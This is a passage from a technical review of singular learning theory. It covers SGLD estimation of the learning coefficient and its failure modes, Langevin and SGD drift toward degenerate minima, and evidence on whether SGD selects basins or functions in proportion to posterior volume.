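Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks to compare five sampling methods, including plain SGLD, on 100 random problems at each of four sizes from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. All five had an average error near zero at some step size, but an estimate that is too low for small steps and too high for large ones will usually be right at some step size in between. Without the exact answer, an experimenter cannot tell which step size that is.

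On the largest networks, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Two methods that adapt the step to each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, though their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradient. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend it partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its steps are too large, its estimates are orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value λ can have in these networks. The other method, which is similar to Adam, gets worse gradually, which is harder to notice. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* also found that RMSProp-SGLD did better than plain SGLD in a separate sweep on a deep linear network.

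The benchmark also measured how often the estimates put two networks in the right order. The adaptive methods did better here too, and they ordered networks well even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This supports the common practice of trusting comparisons more than absolute numbers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) doesn't guarantee that its estimates for transformers, the networks behind language models, are accurate, but it gives reason to believe that their ordering is right.

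No theorem explains why this works. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate those limits. An older result shows that the full-gradient version of the method diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Successful chains presumably never go far enough for this to matter, but why they stay nearby is an open question.

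### How estimates go wrong

A training run often stops at a point that is not a minimum. If the training loss still has a slope g at w*, the chain moves downhill until the pull toward w* balances the slope. This lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ if the slope stays constant over that distance. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 100, a slope of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 1.2, and a slope of 0.1 lowers it by 118. A run that stopped too early can therefore appear more degenerate than one that converged.

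If this effect is large enough, the estimate becomes negative, even though the true λ cannot be. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, interprets a negative value as evidence that the chain found a substantial region of lower loss and that w* was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues note that this can also happen at a genuine local minimum, if the chain moves into a neighbouring region with lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull can prevent this, but the first two may explore too little, and a very strong pull overwhelms the loss gradient. The problem is harder to notice when a slope lowers an estimate from, say, 500 to 400, because the result is still positive.

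The theory also requires the parameters to be at a minimum of the population loss, which a memorising solution generally is not. Estimates taken during training violate the same condition. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) finds that these estimates remain stable if the sampler is pulled strongly enough toward the current parameters, and speculates that it may then be measuring the coefficient of some other function that does have a critical point there. If so, it is unclear how the estimate relates to posterior odds.

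Sampling noise can also overwhelm the loss gradient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tested documented SGLD settings on a large language model whose loss at the starting point was 1.379. The loss averaged 10.562 along the chain, compared with 11.594 in a control run with the loss gradient switched off. The chain had left the minimum and was drifting almost as it would without the loss gradient, so an estimate from it would reveal little about the geometry around w*. With very small steps and a pull toward w* of γ = 1,000,000, the average loss was 1.408, but a pull that strong may also hide much of the local geometry.

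Cullen and colleagues measured the effect of sampler settings in a more ordinary case by re-estimating one trained model's coefficient while changing only γ and the SGLD step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and followed a log-linear relationship with γ. The team concluded that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that comparisons between estimates require identical sampler settings.

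The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the baseline loss, L_n(w*). With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the baseline shifts the estimate by 72. A baseline measured on a single batch can easily be off by 0.001 if the network does not fit its data perfectly.

### What a test of selection needs

To show that SGD prefers minima with lower λ, an experimenter must compare solutions with closely matched losses, which for the original theorem means population losses. The gradient should also be almost zero at the end of each training run.

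All the estimates should use the same sampler settings, data set and loss function. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a fixed loss to compare models trained with different hyperparameters. If one network was trained with weight decay and another without, including the penalty in only one estimate would change the landscape as well as the solution. An experimenter should still check every chain, because Lau and colleagues found that the same step size gave good acceptance rates around some minima and poor ones around others. The comparison should then be repeated at several values of γ and ε to see whether the order of the estimates holds. Using an exact λ, where one is available, avoids most of these problems.

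The claim about separate basins is about how often runs end in each one, so testing it takes many runs. If two basins were equally likely, 14 or more of 20 runs would end in the more degenerate one about 6% of the time, and 70 or more of 100 runs would do so about once in 25,000 times. But this comparison ignores how many starting points each basin attracts. Running gradient descent without noise from the same starting points would give a better baseline for measuring the effect of the noise.

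An experimenter also has to know which other minima SGD could have reached. If every run ends at a minimum with a low coefficient, SGD may have avoided less degenerate solutions, or there may have been none it could reach. Distinguishing these cases requires a list of the alternatives, with their losses and coefficients. Small models with known solutions are therefore useful, even though they are very different from deployed networks.

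Experiments need to control for weight norm and curvature because both often change with λ. Setting a hidden unit's outgoing weights to zero lets its incoming weights vary without changing the network's output, which can lower λ, but it also reduces the weight norm. Weight decay would favour that solution for its small norm alone. Gradient noise may favour low curvature, and the estimator of λ gives lower values when curvature is low. The most informative comparison is between solutions with similar norm and curvature but different λ.

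Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the learning rate, batch size or momentum. They used five seeds for each configuration and kept the sampler settings fixed within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower coefficient estimates and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most cases. The choice of training settings therefore affects the estimate, but the experiment does not establish that SGD selected endpoints for their λ, because it did not control for norm or curvature and nobody knows which other solutions these networks could have reached.

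A coefficient that falls during a run is even weaker evidence for a choice between basins. Cullen and colleagues observed such a fall, averaged over 100 seeds, as networks began to generalise. The population loss was also falling then, and weight decay was acting on the weights, so either could have driven the change. A falling curve also shows only the path the run took. It can support the claim about drift if the run was already on a connected set of minima and the fall reflects λ rather than curvature.

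The second condition can fail even in the two-weight network with minima on uv = 1. Suppose a run drifts along the hyperbola from (10, 1/10) to (1, 1), and an experimenter estimates the coefficient at both points with nβ = 1,086 and a strong pull of γ = 10,000. Even with the population loss and perfect sampling, the estimate falls from 0.48 to 0.15, although the true λ is 1/2 at every point on the path.

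## Movement along a connected set of minima

The average gradient is zero everywhere on a connected set of minima, so only noise can move SGD along the set. If SGD drifts towards lower λ, this noise must tend to carry it to more degenerate points. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* doubted that it does. They could see why SGD would favour broad basins, but considered that idea much older than singular learning theory. They thought the theory added a pull towards the odd points where several broad basins intersect, and they knew of no mechanism that would move SGD there.

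The post's author replied that the weight e^(−β·L), which the post takes to be SGD's long-run distribution, already accounts for the geometry. If SGD reached that distribution, volume would determine where it spent its time. But the author assumed that SGD reaches it, which is what the commenter was asking about, and did not explain how.

Another commenter gave the example of a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. The correct output is always zero, and the loss is u²v². The minima are the points on the two axes, and they all compute the same function. The commenter suggested that it could still matter which minimum a run is approaching if training stops early. A run that stops 0.01 short of (0, 1) in both coordinates multiplies its input by about 0.01, while one that stops 0.01 short of (0, 0) in both coordinates multiplies it by 0.0001.

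### How Langevin noise produces a drift

Larsson, in a paper of August 2026, gives a mechanism for the Langevin process:

dX = −β·∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here V is the training loss, scaled so that its minimum is zero, and the Brownian motion B supplies the isotropic noise, equal in every direction. The process starts on the zero set of V, and Larsson asks how it moves when β is large. His worked example is the loss

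V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are positive whole numbers. The zero set consists of the two axes. On the axis x₂ = 0, away from the origin, λ is 1/(2k₂), and on the axis x₁ = 0 it is 1/(2k₁). Taking k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 gives V = x₁⁴x₂², which is Lau and colleagues' earlier example with the coordinates swapped. Then λ is 1/2 on the axis x₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis x₁ = 0.

Suppose the process starts at (1, 0), on the less degenerate axis. Noise pushes x₂ away from zero, and the steep sides of the valley push it back. With β = 100, x₂ typically stays within about 0.07 of zero. Because x₂ settles quickly and x₁ changes slowly, Larsson treats x₁ as fixed while x₂ reaches its equilibrium distribution, with density proportional to e^(−βV). In that distribution, βV averages 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁. This average equals the λ of the axis, and researchers can use the same relation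 to estimate λ from the average rise in loss.

The gradient's force on the slow variable is −β·∂V/∂x₁, which equals −2k₁·βV/x₁. Replacing βV by its average gives

dX₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂) · (1/X₁) dt + √2 dB₁

The first term is a drift towards the origin that grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. The loss is zero all along the axis, but noise keeps pushing the state slightly up the sides of the valley, where the loss decreases towards the origin because the valley widens in that direction. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, halving x₁ makes the valley four times as wide.

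The drift competes with the noise along the axis. Noise alone raises the average of x₁² at a rate of 2, and the drift lowers it at a rate of 2k₁/k₂. In the example, the drift is −2/x₁, so the average of x₁² falls at a net rate of 2, and a process starting at x₁ = 1 reaches the origin in half a unit of time on average. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps of SGD at learning rate η. With η = 0.01 and suitably scaled isotropic noise, reaching the origin would take about 5,000 steps.

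From the origin, the process can move out only along the axis x₁ = 0, where the drift is −(1/2)/x₂, weak enough for the noise to overcome. The drift on the axis x₂ = 0, where the process started, is too strong, so the process never moves back out along it. Instead it wanders up and down the axis x₁ = 0 forever, often passing through the origin. Its λ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4 without any fall in the loss at the valley floor.

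The LessWrong example is the case k₁ = k₂ = 1, where the crossing differs from the other minima only in its higher multiplicity. The drift of −1/x₁ exactly offsets the increase in the average of x₁² caused by the noise, but the process still eventually reaches the crossing and stops there. So Langevin noise does draw the state to the kind of point the objection was about, though sometimes slowly. By the same equation, about 22% of processes that start at x₁ = 1 have not reached the crossing after one unit of time, and 2.5% have not reached it after ten.

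### Drift towards flatter minima

In this example λ stays at 1/2 until the process reaches the origin, so a difference in λ cannot explain the movement along the axis. The curvature across the valley, 2x₁⁴, does change, falling to zero at the origin.

Larsson describes work by Li and co-authors (2022) as the closest earlier result. They modelled SGD near zero loss with a continuous-time equation and let the learning rate η go to zero while speeding up time by 1/η². They assumed that the points of zero loss form a smooth surface and that the loss curves upwards in every direction off it. They proved that, under these assumptions, the process converges to a random motion on the surface, biased towards places where the curvature in those directions is small.

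For Langevin noise in a straight valley, the drift is minus half the derivative of the logarithm of the curvature. In the example this is −½ · d/dx₁ log(2x₁⁴) = −2/x₁, the same drift that Larsson derives. So until the process reaches the point where the two axes cross, its movement is the familiar drift towards flatter minima. This drift leads to a lower λ because the curvature is zero at that point.

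Moving to a flatter minimum does not always lower the learning coefficient λ. On the hyperbola of minima uv = 1, Langevin noise also pulls the parameters towards the flattest points, but the loss's curvature across the hyperbola never reaches zero and λ is the same at every point.

The learning coefficient λ may also be constant across the minima of a typical overparameterized network's training loss. By Cooper's result, the perfect fits to n training examples normally form a smooth surface, and λ is n/2 everywhere on it. Larsson's analysis then leaves only the drift towards lower curvature. For λ to matter, the set of perfect fits has to contain exceptional points, such as places where parts of the set cross.

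### The general theorem

For a general real-analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero set into pieces on which λ and the multiplicity m are constant. One piece is deeper than another if it has a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher m. Any bounded region contains finitely many types of piece.

The theorem is about the process's *Dirichlet form*, an integral that determines how a random process of this kind moves:

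E_β(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g · e^(−βV) dx

Larsson takes smooth test functions f and g that are zero near all deeper pieces and have gradients along the piece in question, and proves that β^λ · (log β)^(1−m) · E_β(f, g) converges as β grows. The limit is a similar integral over that piece alone, and it defines a continuous random motion there. This motion can leave the piece only through its edge, and every edge point within the region belongs to a deeper piece. Larsson infers that the process should pass through successively deeper pieces and finish in the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero set.

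The limiting integral contains a weight that can grow near a deeper piece. In suitable coordinates, at a distance y from a piece with coefficient λ′, it grows like 1/|y|^p with

p = 1 + (λ/λ′ − 1)(h + 1)

where h is a whole number, zero or larger, that comes from the change of coordinates. In the example λ = 1/2, λ′ = 1/4 and h = 0, so p = 2. If only the multiplicity is higher on the deeper piece, p = 1. Whenever p is at least 1, the total weight near the deeper piece is infinite, which corresponds to a drift strong enough to trap the process there. Larsson expects this at every edge but has not proved it.

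The theorem describes a candidate limit on each piece separately, but does not prove that the Langevin process converges to this motion. Because the test functions are zero near deeper pieces, the theorem also doesn't cover the moment when the motion reaches one. Larsson leaves open how to join the motions on separate pieces into one process. So the fall from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1/4 is a heuristic conclusion in general, even though the drift behind it is easy to derive in the example.

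The theorem also assumes that the process starts on the zero set, so it does not predict which connected set a training run will reach. The theory can apply to a connected set of local minima if the region contains no points with lower loss. But Larsson does not extend it to sets of near-minimizers, where many real runs stop.

Weight decay adds another drift, towards the smallest weights on the piece. In the example, both drifts point towards the origin, so either could cause a run with weight decay to end at lower λ. Larsson's mechanism is easiest to test without weight decay, or where the two drifts point in opposite directions.

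### Why SGD noise behaves differently

Isotropic noise is essential to this mechanism, and SGD does not have it. Consider a model that multiplies its input x by a function Q(w) of its parameters, and take the batch loss to be half the mean squared error. If the targets are pure noise ε, the gradient on a batch is

∇Q · (Q·s − r)

where s is the batch average of x² and r is the batch average of xε. Without that noise r is zero, and the factor Q makes every batch gradient vanish at a perfect fit, so the drift stops.

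Label noise, meaning random errors in the targets that the network cannot fit, keeps r from vanishing. The batch gradient at Q = 0 is then −r·∇Q. For Q = x₁²x₂, whose square is the loss x₁⁴x₂² from before, this noise acts only across the valley when x₂ is zero, and its strength is proportional to x₁². If x and ε have variance 1 and each batch has B examples, Larsson's averaging argument gives a drift per step of about

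−(η²/B) · x₁³

Isotropic noise with variance 1/B in each coordinate would give a drift of −(η²/B)/x₁. This equals the label-noise drift at x₁ = 1 but is 10,000 times stronger at x₁ = 0.1. Label noise restores the direction of the drift, but its drift weakens near the origin, while the isotropic drift grows. With label noise, η = 0.01 and B = 20, moving from x₁ = 1 to 0.5 takes about 300,000 steps, and reaching 0.1 takes nearly ten million. On the axis x₁ = 0, where λ is lower, ∇Q is zero and SGD does not move.

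There is other evidence that label noise changes where training ends. In *SGD vs GD*, Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion find that SGD with label noise lowers the rank of the parameters in two-layer linear networks regardless of the initialization, while gradient descent preserves the rank. Larsson also cites earlier proofs that SGD converges to singular solutions in quadratically parameterized models.

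The usual argument for treating SGD as a Langevin process assumes away this difference. According to Cullen and colleagues, it requires batches to be small compared with the data set and the covariance of the gradients to vary slowly with the parameters. But in the valley above, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 10,000 between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0.1. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also describes earlier work where such uneven noise keeps the weights circulating around critical points.

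Larsson's process also runs in continuous time, so it avoids the convergence failures that Hitchcock and Hoogland describe for Langevin steps of finite size.

### SGD on one- and two-dimensional landscapes

In the Alignment Forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace tested these ideas by running SGD on small polynomial landscapes. Their models have the form Q(w)x. Inputs and targets are independent standard normal variables, so label noise is always present, and the population loss is Q² up to constants. The post defines the coefficient as twice the usual value, so the table instead lists λ as computed by the volume rule.

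| Population loss | λ at the competing minima | Where SGD ended |
|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²·w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Moved slowly along the line towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²·w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin, where m = 2 | Stayed spread along the line |
| (w + w₀)²·(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost all runs at w₀ |
| (w − w₀)⁶·(w + w₀)⁴ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | Each run in the basin where it started |

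Corlouer and Mace started 1,000 runs on each two-dimensional landscape, at random points on the line w₁ = 0, and trained them for 5,000 steps. Away from the origin, the loss in the first row is close to w₂⁴w₁², which has the same form as Larsson's example. Noise pushed the runs off the line and the gradient brought them back slightly closer to the origin, so they moved in a zigzag. They slowed as they approached the origin and did not reach it. The endpoints did not match the posterior either, although Corlouer and Mace conjecture that both would concentrate at the origin after infinite time.

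The cubic drift explains why the runs slowed down. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, the settings reported for other landscapes, a run starting at w₂ = 2 would reach about 1.83 in 5,000 steps, and one starting at w₂ = 1 would reach only 0.98. SGD moves towards the lower λ here, but a plausible training run would end long before λ falls.

On the similar-looking loss in the second row, each run's distance from the origin stayed constant. Q contains w₁² instead of w₁, so its gradient is zero everywhere on the line and label noise has no effect. Langevin noise on the same loss, by contrast, would produce a drift of −1/w₂ and carry the process to the origin.

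Corlouer and Mace present this as SGD failing to reach the most degenerate point, the origin. The posterior concentrates there only because of multiplicity, since λ is 1/4 both there and on the line. Its preference for the origin is therefore only logarithmic. SGD can also fail in this way when λ differs. For Q = x₁³x₂², λ is 1/4 on the axis x₂ = 0 and 1/6 on the axis x₁ = 0. Langevin noise would carry the process from the first axis to the second, but SGD would stay on the first because ∇Q is zero there.

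Noise can also draw SGD towards places where it gets stuck. Close to the line in the second landscape, the noise in w₁ is proportional to w₁. An increase of 10% followed by a decrease of 10% leaves 99% of the original distance from the line, so such random changes tend to shrink that distance. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that gradient noise similarly attracts larger networks to simpler subnetworks, with vanishing or redundant neurons.

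For models of the form Q(w)x, Corlouer and Mace show that the covariance of SGD's noise is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum. SGD therefore has no noise in directions without curvature, which they call "sticky". They stress that their landscapes are very far from those of real networks, and that nobody knows precisely when the proportionality holds for more realistic models.

The one-dimensional landscapes have minima separated by a barrier. On the loss in the third row, 10,000 runs started at random points between the minima, with w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20. Within 500 steps, almost all runs were at the more degenerate minimum, and the fraction in the other basin fell exponentially.

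Curvature explains this result better than λ does. At the minimum −w₀, where λ is 1/2, the curvature is about 168, so the learning rate η times the curvature is 1.68. Gradient descent becomes unstable at a quadratic minimum when this product exceeds 2. The curvature varies from batch to batch, so the product exceeds 2 for about a quarter of batches of 20, and a step on one of those batches lands further from the minimum than it started. Corlouer and Mace found that runs escaped only when η was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above 1.6. Increasing w₀ made escape easier, even though it raises the barrier as well as the curvature.

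Both minima of the loss in the fourth row have zero curvature. No run that started in the basin with λ = 1/4 crossed to the basin with λ = 1/6, even with momentum, although the posterior eventually concentrates entirely at the minimum with λ = 1/6. More runs ended at that minimum, but only because its basin was wider and more runs had started in it.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to model the late stage of training in real networks. They start from the observation that weights then move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, where the distance from the start grows like the square root of time. They compare the low-loss region to a porous material such as soil, in which a particle can move only through the gaps. The learning coefficient λ describes how much open space there is near a minimum. A second number, the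 spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads through that space. The distance then grows as

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

They also derive that the time needed to cross a small region is proportional to ε^λ divided by the strength of the noise and by a measure of how easy the exits are to reach, where ε is the tolerance in loss. For small ε, a lower λ therefore means a longer crossing. This would explain why runs stay in degenerate regions, but not how they get there. The derivation also assumes noise of equal strength along the degenerate directions, whereas Corlouer and Mace found no noise along them.

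Hennick and De Baerdemacker use a single noise strength D for all directions, which they justify by proving that the noise gets arbitrarily close to isotropic as the learning rate falls or the batch size rises. But their proof only bounds the absolute difference, which shrinks because all the noise shrinks. The ratios between directions stay the same. A direction without noise has none at any learning rate, and a longer run doesn't add any.

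With a single D, and in units where the coefficient of the gradient is 1, the equilibrium density of SGD is proportional to e^(−L_n(w)/D). Raising this density to the power nD gives e^(−n·L_n(w)), which becomes the posterior after multiplication by the prior. In this sense SGD's distribution is a tempered posterior. D depends on λ through

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where ξ is the length scale over which the model averages. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a limit on access: SGD concentrates in some areas more than the posterior does because it cannot easily reach others.

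The result applies only within a region where D, and therefore λ, is roughly constant and an equilibrium exists. Within such a region, two parameters with equal training loss have equal density. Determining whether SGD prefers a region with lower λ to one with higher λ would also require knowing how often runs move between them, which the equilibrium formula does not give.

Their experiments cover image classifiers and small language models trained on short stories. Distance grew over time in a way that fitted a power law very well, with R² of at least 0.98 for the six larger models they list. They also report that d_s is no larger than λ, as their theory requires. But they calculate d_s as 2λ times the fitted exponent of the distance curve, so d_s is at most λ exactly when that exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ. The check therefore confirms that the weights spread more slowly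 than in ordinary diffusion, but doesn't show that λ controls the speed.

A correlation between λ and the distance travelled would be better evidence. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report a strong one for SGD on handwritten digits, at large batch sizes and low learning rates, but they did not find it for Adam. They estimated λ from one chain of 400 draws per network and discarded no early steps, so their estimates may be too low.

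To compare SGD with the posterior directly, they trained 500 ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, from different random starts to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They used 512 examples, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01. They discarded the runs that had not converged and grouped the remaining solutions into clusters. Before tempering, SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

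That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit the distribution of the SGD runs. They also sampled the posterior with SGLD chains started from the SGD endpoints with the lowest loss and the lowest coefficient estimates, so the chains may have missed solutions that SGD never found. The fitted ξ also affects how D depends on λ. For a fixed d_s, D is higher where λ is lower, as they say, only if ξ is above 1. At ξ = 0.5 the relation is reversed.

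The SGD endpoints concentrated at low coefficient estimates, but nobody has listed the alternatives. The runs were also short for a theory of long-run behaviour. At four batches per epoch, 200 epochs is 800 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is less than a tenth of one unit of time in Larsson's limit, so even isotropic noise would have had little time to move the runs along a set of minima.

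## Choice between separate basins

Two minima are separate for practical purposes if every path between them rises so high in loss that SGD is very unlikely to cross during a normal training run. A preference for lower λ would then have to affect how many runs end up in each basin.

### Starting points and posterior mass

Let p₀(w) be the density of the random starting points and D the basin of a minimum. With infinitely small, noiseless steps, the fraction of runs that end there is

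∫_D p₀(w) dw

The posterior mass of the same region is proportional to

∫_D φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)) dw

Even if the prior φ equals p₀, the integrals differ by the factor e^(−n·L_n(w)). In the first integral, a point high on the slope counts as much as a point at the bottom. In the second, almost all the weight comes from points whose loss is within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum. λ describes the region near the bottom and doesn't measure how far the slopes extend. With gradient noise, each starting point has only a probability of ending in D, and the average of those probabilities need not equal the posterior mass.

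A one-parameter example shows how far apart the two can be. Take the loss

L(w) = w² · (w − 1)⁴

The loss has a sharp minimum at w = 0, with λ = 1/2, and a degenerate one at w = 1, with λ = 1/4. It rises to 0.022 at w = 1/3 between them. Noiseless descent takes 83% of starting points to the sharp minimum if they are spread evenly from −8 to 2, and 77% to the degenerate one if they are spread evenly from −2 to 8. With a flat prior over either range, the posterior puts about 10 times as much probability near the degenerate minimum as near the sharp one at 10,000 examples, and about 100 times as much at 100 million. The number of examples doesn't affect where the noiseless runs end.

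The chance of finding an ideal sampler in a given basin is proportional to the posterior mass there, wherever the sampler started. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers such a sampler, a Langevin process that runs forever at the temperature that matches the posterior.

One basin can also contain minima with different λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that the learning coefficient of a region is the smallest local coefficient within it, so the most degenerate point determines the basin's posterior mass for large n. If a run stops at a less degenerate point, an estimate of λ there can be too high for the basin as a whole.

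### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* still gives a reason to expect bigger basins to attract more runs. According to this hypothesis, networks generalise well because solutions that generalise occupy far more of parameter space, so almost any method of reducing the loss is likely to find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the basic calculation that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. For 1,000 parameters, that is a factor of about 10^301. SGD could be far from sampling basins in proportion to their volume and still land in the larger one nearly every time.

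The same paper describes tests in which researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, so that the networks learned solutions that generalise very badly. These networks reached minima with much smaller volumes than ordinary ones. But the paper points out that gradient descent may miss even flatter minima, because many small basins together can attract more runs than one large basin.

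The volume hypothesis is not specifically about λ, because widening a bowl changes only the constant c in the volume rule.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, is likely false for real networks. Even SGLD would take unrealistically long to reach the posterior, and SGD's distribution also doesn't match the posterior on small scales. The paper suggests a weaker version, in which the optimizer only has to choose among low-loss parameters reasonably fairly relative to the prior. A mismatch on small scales matters less for that version than for a claim about λ, because λ is defined by the limit of small tolerances.

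### Counting functions instead of basins

Nobody can list the basins of a large network, but researchers can count the functions that training finds. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They treated two networks as having learned the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 other images. This definition allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different functions that all fit the training set.

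They trained a million networks from independent random starts to estimate how often SGD finds each function. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and each run stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. For the posterior, they used the initialization distribution as the prior. Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network, and drew a million samples from its posterior.

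The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. A shared function's probabilities under SGD and the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although an average function has a probability of only about 10^−30. The SGD networks had a slightly higher error rate on the 100 images, 1.88% compared with 1.61% for the posterior samples. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier found similar agreement for networks learning Boolean functions, though SGD may have diverged from the posterior in some cases.

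Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to the enormous differences in how much parameter space each function occupies. When one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, it would be surprising if fewer starting points led to the larger one. They compare this to evolution, which often finds common outcomes first without ever reaching equilibrium.

If this explanation is right, agreement should weaken when the volumes differ less. One test replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, which makes the posterior less concentrated on a few functions. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the optimizer's runs. The trained networks also had a higher test error than the posterior samples, 13.4% compared with 5.8%.

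Training settings changed the results too. With the optimizer Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better instead. Adam and Adagrad found functions with similar frequencies to each other, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer or the batch size, so it cannot account for these differences.

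### Why agreement over functions is not selection by λ

At 10,000 examples, a difference of only 0.25 in λ would produce a factor of ten in probability, or 2.3 in log odds. The comparison might therefore be precise enough to test λ if anyone knew the coefficients of these solutions, but Mingard and colleagues measured a different kind of volume.

The posterior probability of a function sums over all the parameters that produce it, which may lie in many basins with different coefficients. For the cross-entropy experiments, Mingard and colleagues also defined the posterior by classification error, counting only parameters that label every training image correctly. A small change in the weights usually leaves every label the same, so the parameters with zero error fill regions of nonzero volume in parameter space. This volume does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does, so λ for this error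 is zero for every function. All the differences in posterior probability therefore come from the constant c.

The squared-error experiments avoid that problem but replace the network with a Gaussian process, which describes a distribution over outputs. λ measures the degeneracy of the network's individual weights, which the Gaussian process does not contain.

The prior is the initialization distribution, so a function with a high posterior probability is one that random networks already tend to express before training. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main bias of their network is present before training starts. This is consistent with the initialization determining the outcome and λ having no role.

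Later studies disagree about how well volume predicts generalisation. In one set of experiments, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training set, and these networks generalised poorly. In another, volume estimates based on molecular dynamics supported the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that the two sets of experiments used training sets of different sizes. It studies sizes in between, using binary networks, a simplified discrete kind, and an algorithm that estimates how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient training generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the earlier MNIST results, where SGD and the posterior agreed much more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

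### Learning rate as a temperature

Noise could make the starting point less important by letting runs cross between basins. How much noise remains late in training depends on the learning rate and on whether the network can fit all its data. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, propose that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises

F = U − T·S

Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights (a measure of how widely they spread), and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. With a flat prior, the lowest possible value of F = U − T·S at T = 1/n equals Watanabe's free energy divided by n. If SGD minimised F over the whole parameter space, it would therefore favour lower λ among basins of equal loss, at least at low temperatures.

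The experiments test a narrower claim about the region that a single run explores. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each learning rate, with a batch size of 128. They kept the weights on a sphere because changing the weight norm changes the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. They estimated S from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors along the run, and calculated T from how much U changed with S.

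In a network with 8 channels, which was too small to fit all the training images, T rose smoothly with the learning rate. A 64-channel network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and T decayed towards zero.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients of individual examples. In the narrow network, these gradients average to zero at a minimum but do not vanish individually, so batch gradients remain noisy, unlike at a perfect fit. The 64-channel network fell between the two cases. With all 50,000 training images, the individual gradients shrank more slowly than their average, roughly as its 0.78th power. On smaller subsets the exponent approached 1, the value they expect when a network can fit every training example.

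They did not study crossings between basins. If SGD's typical wait before a crossing grows like e^(barrier/T), as it does with Langevin noise, a temperature T near zero should keep an overparameterized network at a low learning rate in whichever basin it has entered by the time the noise dies away. Any selection among basins would have to happen earlier, while the loss is still high.

In the one-parameter example, the barrier is 0.022, so the exponential factor is about 9 at T = 0.01 and more than 3 billion at T = 0.001. The long-run odds in favour of the degenerate minimum grow like (1/T)^(1/4), so the same cooling multiplies them by only about 1.8. Cooling therefore strengthens the equilibrium preference slightly but makes equilibrium much harder to reach. If training begins with a high learning rate and ends with a low one, the final counts should reflect the temperature at which crossings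 became rare, not the lower temperature at the end.

### SGD against other kinds of noise

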